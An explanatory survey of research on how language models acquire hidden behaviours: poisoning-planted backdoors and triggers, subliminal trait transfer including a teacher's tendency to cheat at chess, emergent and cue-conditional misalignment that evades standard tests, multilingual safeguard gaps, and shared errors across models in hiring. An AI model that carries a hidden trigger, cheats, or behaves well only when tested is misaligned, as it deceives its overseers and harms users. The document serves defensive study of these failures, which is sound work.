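*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example of a model whose behavior changes only under a rare condition. A small model is trained to answer "What is the capital of Peru?" with "Lima", even if the user suggests Quito. But some of its training examples begin with an odd phrase, and those train it to agree with the user instead. The finished model answers correctly unless somebody types the phrase. This hidden rule is a backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger. A tester would have to guess the phrase to find the backdoor, and an output filter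 would catch "Quito" only if it had the correct answer to check against.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Pretraining data come largely from the public web, where an attacker can publish documents that plant a backdoor. This is a form of data poisoning. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would make poisoning harder as training sets grow.

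In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. The researchers then compared the text each model wrote with and without the trigger.

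The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though these made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. It did not work with 100. In fine-tuning, success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

This is good evidence that a larger training set doesn't dilute the poison in the range tested, but weaker evidence about the danger to deployed models. Some open models now have more than 600 billion parameters, and the number of poisoned documents needed may not stay constant up to that size. A filter could also easily recognise gibberish, which Souly and colleagues chose because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

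Later results conflict on whether backdoors survive further training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoors from pretraining could survive later training on clean data, more often in larger models, while the models otherwise behaved normally and scored as well as clean ones. Its main tests poisoned 0.1% of the data, a far larger share than 250 documents would be. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on human preferences deactivated a backdoor that the researchers had planted during fine-tuning. The experiments introduced the poison at different stages, which may explain the difference.

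Developers can control which sources enter the training set, record where documents came from, and continue training on clean data. Souly and colleagues found that continued clean training slowly weakened one of their backdoors. None of these measures shows that a finished model has no backdoor, because no test can try every possible trigger. An auditor can also examine the parameters directly, as *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* does.

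### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A model can also acquire a trait from data in which no single item looks wrong. Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that the student can acquire traits of the teacher that are unrelated to that output, an effect they called subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, and asked the student for its favourite animal. Students often named the teacher's favourite more frequently than they had before fine-tuning.

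Cloud and colleagues found this transfer when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model. Their explanation is that two copies with the same starting parameters respond similarly to training. Learning to imitate the teacher's numbers moves the student's parameters toward the teacher's, which can also give the student the teacher's preference.

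*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that the effect is stronger when teacher and student share an origin, but can occur when they don't. The study mainly used small models of about 160 million parameters and compared students with controls trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students preferred the animal more strongly than every control did, and the median increase among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting parameters and were trained on their data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

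Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It disappeared when they adjusted all the student's parameters instead of using LoRA, a method that uses less compute because it trains only a small add-on. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's message. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when given the same system prompt as in training, and in 13% when given none. Tang and colleagues got transfer when they adjusted all the parameters, but in a different and much smaller model. A developer therefore can't count on either result for a new pair of models.

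To find out what carries the preference, Tang and colleagues also recorded how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The new lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in one family of models, but only 5% to 36% in another. Where the frequencies carry the trait, a filter that checks one list at a time cannot detect it.

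*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a teacher model passed on to a student model a tendency to cheat, a more harmful trait than a fondness for cats. The teacher cheated at a chess game that it could not win honestly. The researchers trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's number lists, including the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next tokens. The student then tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the untrained model and at most 7% for students of honest or randomly altered teachers. In another test, which did not use those probabilities, a teacher skilled at counting letters answered unrelated questions. Students trained on its answers counted letters correctly 44% of the time, compared with 27% for the control.

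Some risk remains even if developers take the obvious precaution of choosing a teacher with a different origin from the student's and testing it for unwanted traits first. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's full probabilities, an increasingly common method, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage in passing on traits, so a different origin may offer little protection there. Cleaning the data may not be enough either. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried 11 ways of filtering or rewriting data that carried a related kind of poison. None reliably removed it, though audits of the finished model sometimes detected it.

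### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two comparison models from the original experiment. One was trained on secure code written for the same requests. The other was trained on the same insecure code, but in its training data users asked for that code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Neither became broadly misaligned in the original tests, so the insecure code alone did not seem to cause the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that the cause was the malicious intent implied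 by giving users insecure code they had not asked for.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI, including by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. They propose that a model learns in pretraining to write as many kinds of character, including villains. On this account, a villain would plausibly write insecure code, so training on such code makes the model more likely to write as a villain in any context. They found a pattern of internal activity associated with morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it reduced such answers in the fine-tuned models.

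An experiment in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this. Blocking a similar internal pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size left it at 27.5%. Still, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for such broad generalisation as an open question.

Estimates of how common the effect is also differ. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that in the original study, 20% of answers to its eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance were. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on secure and insecure code. GPT-4o became misaligned, but only two of the open models did so in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. In *Data Attribution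 of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), every model became misaligned in every subject area, at rates from 17% to 35%. Differences in training data may account for some of the gap, since Wang and colleagues found that bad advice had a stronger effect than insecure code.

Several remedies look effective in ordinary tests. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned model on secure code, and 35 steps of four examples each reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Schreiber and Goldstein stopped training before misalignment appeared, which preserved an average of 93% of what the model had learned about the task. Other developers mix good examples with the bad ones.

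The *Conditional misalignment* experiments show how such a model can pass a test and still misbehave. The researchers added a cue to the test questions that resembled the bad training examples:

| Model and training | Cue in the test | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recipes of which 20% were poisonous fish dishes | user is bored on a fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
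| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good chat answers | request to format the answer as a piece of code | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good chat answers | the same formatting request | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | question presented as class material | near 0% | 7.1% |

The last row also weakens the original comparison, because the group that had seemed unaffected was misaligned when given the right cue, although GPT-4o with the same training was barely affected. The third row is more encouraging, because good training after the bad greatly reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

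Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the bad training examples that makes the behaviour expected, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This is meant to make the model link the behaviour to the instruction instead of adopting it generally. But in the same experiments, harmless instructions could also trigger the behaviour, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". A newer version of the method, described in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), has a similar weakness.

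Early stopping may share this problem, because a developer needs a test to tell when misalignment begins. Schreiber and Goldstein report that one of their early-stopped models behaved like the fully trained version when they used adversarial prompts. Internal measurements could give an earlier warning. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the villain-like pattern was already more active when 5% of the training data was bad, although the model gave no misaligned answers in their standard evaluation at that level.

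Runtime controls can still prevent some of the harm. An output filter would probably catch praise for Nazis, but subtly wrong medical advice is much harder to recognise. Developers can also adjust a model's internal activity while it runs. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), this lowered the rate of misaligned answers in a 70-billion-parameter model from 41% to between 21% and 24%.

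### Leaving knowledge out

Developers can also remove documents before training so that the model never learns something dangerous. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with knowledge related to biological weapons. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, one on all the data and the others on filtered versions.

The simplest filter removed any document containing at least two words from a list of technical terms. It removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, including many harmless ones. A second version passed some of the flagged documents to a small model that checked whether they were about the unwanted subject. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

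Filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the subject when they had to judge each possible answer separately, and they lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the subject by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. The researchers also tested circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a subject. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid that protection, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

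These results cover small models and mostly multiple-choice questions, so they don't show what a larger model could work out from related knowledge. Filtering also can't stop a model from using a document that someone gives it, and the filtered models answered well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages used together. So a company whose filtered model can search the web still needs a runtime control on what the model retrieves.

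Filtering works less well against tendencies such as toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other teams that filtered toxic and harmful text from pretraining data. After safety training, some of their models were easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues ran their own tests on one team's models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to harmful fine-tuning.

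O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on how much specialised information a model needs. A laboratory procedure consists of precise facts from a small number of documents, so a model that wasn't trained on them can't easily reconstruct it. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no specialised facts, and a model may even need training on some abusive text to recognise and avoid it. This explanation fits the results so far, but they present it as a hypothesis. Developers still depend on later training and runtime checks to control such tendencies.

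### Languages with little training text

Gaps in training data can also cause harm when nobody has removed anything. The web contains far more English than Tagalog, for example, and safety training has a similar imbalance. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Yong, Menghini and Bach, who sent unsafe requests to a widely used model. The model's safeguards failed for fewer than 1% of the requests in English and for 79% after translation into languages with little training text. That model is now old, so its failure rate is weak evidence about current models, but newer tests still find gaps in the filters meant to catch such failures.

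A filter is usually a trained model too, so it can have the same gap. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter for harmful requests that, when trained only on English, was much more likely to miss such requests in translation. When the developers added translations of the harmful examples but not of the harmless ones, the filter learned to treat non-Latin writing as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. To fix this, the developers included both harmful and harmless examples in every language.

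Translated examples may not resemble what people write. *SingGuard* (2026) compares filters on two multilingual tests, one with the same prompts in many languages and one with real toxic prompts collected in several languages. The scores run from 0 to 1 and combine how many harmful prompts a filter catches with what share of the prompts it flags are harmful. Qwen3Guard fell from 0.84 on the first test to 0.52 on the second, and WildGuard from 0.77 to 0.55. Language may not explain the whole drop, since the second test may be harder in other ways. SingGuard's own filter scored 0.89 on the second test, which suggests that better training can close much of the gap.

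When a model and its filter share a weakness, their errors multiply. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of dangerous requests in English, and the filter misses 10% of those answers. In another language, the model fails on 10% of requests and the filter misses half:

English: 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2% of requests lead to harm

Other language: 0.10 × 0.50 = 5% of requests lead to harm

These numbers are invented, but they show how a fivefold gap in each part becomes a 25-fold gap for the user. If only a few of a company's users write in the second language, the overall failure rate will barely change, so the company has to measure each language separately.

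Better data can reduce the gap. *CREST* (2025) groups 100 languages by similarity and trains a filter on 13 with plenty of text, so that what the filter learns can carry over to similar languages. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) used local examples to build *LionGuard 2*, a filter for Singapore that the government there now uses. It outperformed several commercial and open systems across 17 tests, but it only partly supports Tamil, one of the country's four official languages.

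A company can also translate each message into English before checking it, but translation tends to be worst in the languages with the least text.

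## Models and measurements of many AI systems making the same mistakes

Models from different companies can share a weakness, just as a model and its filter can. A person who tries one company's model after another may therefore get the same mistake every time.

Suppose ten employers use software to screen job applications, and each wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is:

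0.1¹⁰ = 1 in 10,000,000,000

If all ten use one model that always gives the same answer about the same person, anyone it rejects once gets rejected every time, so the chance of being rejected by all ten is 1 in 10.

Suppose 10,000 qualified people apply to all ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 1,000 of them. If the errors are independent, about 6,500 people get at least one wrongful rejection, but almost everyone also gets an acceptance. With the shared model, all ten employers wrongly reject the same 1,000 people and none of the other 9,000.

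An employer that audits its own software finds an error rate of 10% whether or not the other nine employers reject the same applicants. Even a complete record of the employer's own decisions would not reveal this overlap to its monitor, because detecting it requires matching applicants across all ten employers' records.

### Comparing shared failures with chance

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure for this. They call it a systemic failure when a person gets a bad outcome from every decision-maker, and they divide the observed rate of such failures by the rate that independent errors would produce:

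H = share of people whom all k systems fail ÷ (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Here fᵢ is the failure rate of system i. If H is 1, systemic failures are as common as chance predicts. In the example, H is 0.1 ÷ 0.1¹⁰, or one billion. If two employers shared the model, H would be 10, although the chance of being rejected by both would still be 1 in 10. H therefore doesn't measure how many people are affected.

The researchers then tested whether sharing training data raises H. They trained small models for several prediction tasks on records of German borrowers and on US census data. The models for different tasks learned either from the same people's records or from those of different people drawn from the same population. Sharing records usually raised H, but error rates were almost identical, so a check on accuracy would have missed the change. In the census data, H was also higher for individuals than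 for racial groups, so a check for racial bias could miss it too.

Sharing a pretrained model had mixed effects. In a test with photographs of celebrities, models built on a shared pretrained model had a lower H than models trained from scratch on the photographs. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the shared model's broader pretraining data kept the models built on it from learning quirks of the photo collection.

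### A better algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

Shared errors can also hurt employers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank candidates with its own reviewers, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

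A simplified example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. One candidate is a star, worth 1 to either firm, and the others are worth 0. A firm's own reviewers rank the star first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 80% of the time. Any ranking that doesn't put the star first puts them far down the list.

| Who uses the algorithm | Chance that firm 1 hires the star | Chance that firm 2 does | Total |
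|---|---|---|---|
| neither firm | 42% | 42% | 84% |
| only firm 1 | 56% | 36% | 92% |
| both firms | 40% | 40% | 80% |

If neither firm uses the algorithm, the first to choose hires the star 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, the second firm has a 60% chance, which brings the total to 84%. If both use the algorithm, the total is 80%, because the second firm uses the same list and misses the star whenever the first firm does.

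Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its competitor does. It gets 56% instead of 42% if the competitor relies on reviewers, and 40% instead of 36% if the competitor has the algorithm. Both therefore adopt it and get 40%, although both would get 42% if they both relied on reviewers.

With these reviewers, this happens only if the algorithm's accuracy is between 75% and 84%. Below 75%, a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm does better with its own reviewers. Above 84%, the algorithm alone finds the star more often than two independent reviews do.

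Kleinberg and Raghavan's general proof starts at the lower end of this range, where a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm is indifferent between using the algorithm and using its own reviewers. If both firms use the algorithm, each therefore does only as well as a firm that uses reviewers against a competitor with the algorithm. Both would do better if both used reviewers, because a less accurate competitor leaves more good candidates behind. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers it, but both are still worse off than if both used reviewers.

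The proof requires two conditions. One is that the firm choosing second does better when the firm before it is less accurate. The other is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, either ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. Some standard models of ranking errors meet both conditions, but others don't. In the Plackett–Luce model, for instance, a copy of the competitor's ranking is as good as an equally accurate independent one, so sharing a ranking does no harm.

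The losses in the paper's more ordinary cases are small. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it, and in another case the total falls by about 4%. Kleinberg and Raghavan can construct much worse cases, but *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in one type of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that welfare can improve greatly if firms respond strategically to the shared scores, instead of all interviewing the same top candidates.

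### How often two models give the same wrong answer

Real companies fall somewhere between fully independent errors and a single shared model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured where, using three datasets:

- HuggingFace: 349 models, mostly open ones, answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions.
- Helm: 71 models, many of them commercial, answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions.
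- Résumés: 20 models rating 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, with human ratings for 450 of the 1,800 pairs.

For the two sets of questions, the comparison covered only cases where both models in a pair were wrong, since two good models will agree on many right answers. On Helm, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

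Some of this overlap comes from shared companies and architectures. On HuggingFace, a pair's agreement was about 7 percentage points higher if both models came from the same company, and about 8 points higher if they had the same base architecture. On Helm, coming from the same company added only 2 points, and accuracy had more effect. The regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the models.

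The effect of accuracy is worrying if it means that better models are converging on the same misconceptions, but it could also come from the questions. Questions that good models still get wrong may have a wrong option that is nearly right, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike.

They also used some models to judge the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. A runtime monitor that relies on a model similar to the one it monitors would miss errors for the same reason.

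### Hiring with twenty models

Kim and colleagues used the résumé ratings to simulate hiring. In the first simulation, up to 20 firms advertised the same job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). If all the firms used one model, 75% would get none. When each firm used a model picked at random from the 20, about 20% got none. Some of those people may have been unsuited to the job. Using only the latest model from each company excluded somewhat more people than a random mix, but far fewer than a single model did.

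The second simulation limits the number of jobs. Thirty firms hire one person each from 60 applicants, so half the applicants go without a job whatever software the firms use. The applicants who were hired did best when all the firms used the same model, because the people it ranked highly got offers from many firms and could choose the one they liked most.

For the firms, a smaller version with human ratings gave results close to the theory. Among the markets that used language models, those using a single randomly chosen model were the least likely to place the best applicants. Those using the latest models did best, even though these models' errors overlap more than those of a random mix, so accuracy mattered more than diversity in this case.

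These are simulations with 2024 models and short lists of résumés. They don't show how often real firms use the same model or follow its ratings.

### Measurements on newer models

For two systems with error rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both are wrong depends only on those rates and on the correlation ρ between their errors:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula in a study of 15 open-weight models that judge whether claims are true. With one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activity, the error correlation averaged 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. For two employers with 10% error rates, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the chance of a double rejection from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving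 both error rates and leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce it to 2.0%. In the study's tests, choosing a second model from another family made little difference. Both models accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families and 9.8% when they came from the same family, and a second method of reading the models showed a slight difference in the opposite direction.

With more than two systems, correlations between pairs are not enough to work out how often all of them fail together. Suppose three models answer four questions. In the first case, all three are wrong on the first question, and each is also wrong on a different one of the remaining three. In the second case, none is wrong on the first question, and a different pair is wrong on each of the remaining three. In both cases, each model makes two errors and each pair is wrong together exactly once, but all three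 fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured the all-fail rate, the share of questions that every model gets wrong, for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics questions, or 5.2%. Estimating the rate from correlations between pairs of models' errors gives about 2.3%. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong. The rate was 7.9% for programming tasks and 12.7% for graduate-level science questions asked without answer options.

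Other tests on panels of models also found shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but majority voting provides no way to identify which one.

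Even a single shared model doesn't always give the same answer. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. If the ten employers' shared model varied its answers a little, the chance of ten rejections would be somewhat below 1 in 10.

The overlap in AI models' errors should also be compared with the overlap in human errors, because employers would otherwise rely on recruiters, who also make some of the same mistakes as each other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but these come from earlier research that used different questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

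### Whether a shared model leaves more people out

Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 model, has since defended monoculture against several objections. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. An applicant the first firm turns down may be next on the list when the second firm hires.

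This is a serious problem for the opening example, which assumes that every employer accepts everyone who passes its screen. With independent errors, all 10,000 applicants then get an offer, and with the shared model only 9,000 do. Employment would differ by 1,000 only if there were 1,000 more jobs in the first case. If the ten employers have 9,000 jobs between them, 1,000 qualified people go without one either way. The example is right about rejections but exaggerates their effect on employment. Kim and colleagues' second simulation also shows this, since half of its applicants were always left without a job.

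Hedden and Raghavan argue that diverse algorithms can also leave out the same people every year, so this possibility alone doesn't make monoculture worse. Suppose two firms each hire one person. Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, so they hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the next year, the firms hire the same two people and B is left out again. If both firms had instead shared the ranking A, B, C, C would have been left out the first year but hired when the ranking reversed.

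That reply depends on the ranking changing. If a shared model gives someone a low score because of a lasting trait, that person stays at the bottom of every list. Hedden and Raghavan mention Kyle Behm, who was rejected repeatedly and later learned that all the firms had used the same algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition. But they also note that a single algorithm may be easier to audit for discrimination than a mixture of many.

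Only some markets have a fixed number of places, too. Hedden and Raghavan expect lending and university admissions to resemble hiring, because money and places are limited, but they leave medicine to future work. The opening example seems to apply in full to medicine, because one patient's correct diagnosis doesn't take one away from anybody else. If ten hospitals use one model to read scans and it overlooks a patient's tumour, a second opinion from another of them won't help.

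### Effort, gaming and lost information

One might also object that a shared algorithm takes away people's control over their prospects. A rejected applicant can improve the application and try a firm that judges it differently, but this doesn't help if every firm uses the same fixed score. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a good algorithm would respond to new qualifications, and that having firms use different algorithms rewards people who can send many applications. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job if the firms' preferences were random, but only about twice as likely if the firms shared a model.

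Applicants who want to raise their score without becoming better at the job may also be more tempted to game a shared algorithm. But when firms use different algorithms, an applicant can pick one firm and game its system. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that some arguments about agency favor shared algorithms and others favor diverse ones, which seems right.

Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the information that monoculture loses. Ten independent assessments contain more information than one, and a shared system may never try a good candidate who made a poor start. In their simulations, diverse algorithms hired better people than one equally accurate shared algorithm, but a shared algorithm that averaged all the separate assessments did better still. Averaging works only if somebody can collect those assessments, and they doubt that this is always practical.

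### Hard questions or shared mistakes

Any claim that models agree too much needs a baseline for expected agreement. Kim and colleagues compared the 60% agreement rate on Helm with a random choice among three wrong options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) argues that this baseline is too simple, because models favour certain answer positions and so can pick the same wrong option without sharing a misconception. Its small test of 46 questions accounts for this and still suggests some overlap in mistakes between GPT-4.1 and Claude models.

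*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyses the two leaderboards from the 2025 study, which Garg co-wrote, using a baseline that allows some questions to be harder than others. On Helm, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. On HuggingFace, some excess correlation remained, and the models clustered by developer.

The opening example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a fifth of qualified applicants have unusual CVs, and each employer, working independently, wrongly rejects half of these people and nobody else. Each employer's error rate is still 10%, but the chance that all ten reject the same person is now:

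0.2 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 5,000

That is about two million times the original figure, so H is about two million even though the employers share nothing. A high H is therefore weak evidence that a shared model is the cause.

The result also depends on which models an analyst includes. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, the excess correlation seemed to vanish, because a question that all of them got wrong counted as hard. It reappeared as they added other companies' models, some of which got those questions right. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of agreement as independent behaviour. They advise choosing a baseline for stated reasons, trying several, and investigating if the results differ.

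Their baseline is also open to question. It gives every answer option its own difficulty, so it treats a wrong option that most models tend to choose as a property of the question, while someone worried about shared misconceptions would count it as monoculture.

Much of the dispute is about causes. For an applicant, ten rejections have the same effect whether they come from a shared model or an unusual CV. The number of people whom every system fails and Chen's 5.2% don't depend on any baseline, but the baseline matters for choosing a remedy. If the employers share a model, some could switch to another, but if the CVs are hard to read, switching won't help much.

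### Getting different errors from the same data

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer with one dataset can train k accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. The answer depends on the source of the errors.

Some errors come from gaps in the data. Suppose 1% of qualified applicants belong to a group with an unusual career path. A random sample of 100 records has a 37% chance of including no one from the group (0.99¹⁰⁰). All k models may then reject the whole group, since nothing in the data shows that its members are qualified. Training more models on the same records can't fix this, but more data can. The chance of missing the group falls to 0.7% with 500 records and 0.004% with 1,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that some extra data is necessary in the worst case. The amount grows only with the logarithm of the reduction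 in joint failures that the developer wants.

Other errors come from random choices made during training, such as the starting parameters. A developer can reduce joint failures of this kind by training again on the same data with new random choices. Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for learning methods that are "replicable": if the random choices stay fixed, two different samples give the same prediction about a person with probability at least 1 − ρ. If a single model is wrong about someone with probability q, and q is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible samples:

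chance that all k models are wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With ten models, q = 10% and ρ = 0.01%, this is about 1 in 6 million, but it applies to only 99% of samples. All ten models could fail in the remaining 1%, so the overall guarantee is about 1 in 100. That is still ten times better than the shared model in the opening example. Such a method also needs a lot of data, roughly in proportion to 1/ρ².

Cohen and colleagues therefore consider splitting the data more practical in most cases. If each of the ten employers trains on a separate part, and each part is large enough to keep the error at 10%, the chance of ten errors returns to 1 in ten billion. This takes ten times as much data as training one model. If the amount of data is fixed, each model gets less and may become less accurate. Even so, in one idealised setting, two models trained on separate halves have a better guarantee against joint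 errors than one model trained on everything and used twice.

All these results concern yes-or-no decisions by models that learn from a single dataset. Employers who screen applicants with a language model usually start from one that someone else pretrained, and splitting their own hiring records would not remove errors already in that model. Cohen and colleagues leave shared pretrained components to future work.

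## Observations of AI in large-scale use

The hiring studies used simulated employers, and the studies of shared errors tested models without users. Real users can ignore a model's suggestion, edit it or ask for something different, so similar models don't necessarily lead to similar results. Checking whether they do requires records of what people made or decided.

### Programs that look more alike

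Kaggle runs machine-learning contests and keeps a public archive of contestants' code. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 programs from 285 contests between 2019 and mid-2026 and compared trends before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Everyone in a contest works on the same problem, so differences between their programs mostly reflect the contestants' choices.

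One of those choices is trivial. Many programs use random numbers, and a programmer can set a starting value, or seed, so that a second run gives the same result. Almost any number will do, but programmers have long liked 42 because of a joke in Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Before ChatGPT, the share of seeded programs that used 42 was rising by about 0.3 percentage points a month. Afterwards it rose by about 1.2 points a month, and by May 2026 it was 92%. (Burtch's text gives the later rate as 0.92 points, but the regression table shows that 0.92 is the increase in the rate.)

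Burtch then compared whole programs with two measures. The first counts the words and symbols that programs share, which captures style. The second uses a model built for searching code, which places programs close together if they do similar things. On 25 artificial programs that combined five methods with five ways of naming variables, the first measure grouped the programs by naming style and the second by method.

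| Change in monthly trend after ChatGPT (95% interval) | Style | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between programs | −0.0017 (−0.0029 to −0.0005) | −0.0007 (−0.0021 to 0.0006) |
| Number of independent ways in which programs vary | −0.160 (−0.239 to −0.081) | +0.044 (−0.019 to 0.106) |

Style became more uniform on both measures. The average distance started at about 0.78 and fell by roughly 0.07 over three and a half years. Burtch found no significant change in approach. The first row is weak evidence that approach did not change, because its interval includes a fall as large as the one in style. The second row is stronger evidence because its interval excludes a comparable fall.

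Variable names, library names and routine steps such as loading data converged most, while calls to machine-learning algorithms didn't detectably converge. Burtch attributes this difference to contestants telling an assistant which method to use and leaving the details to it.

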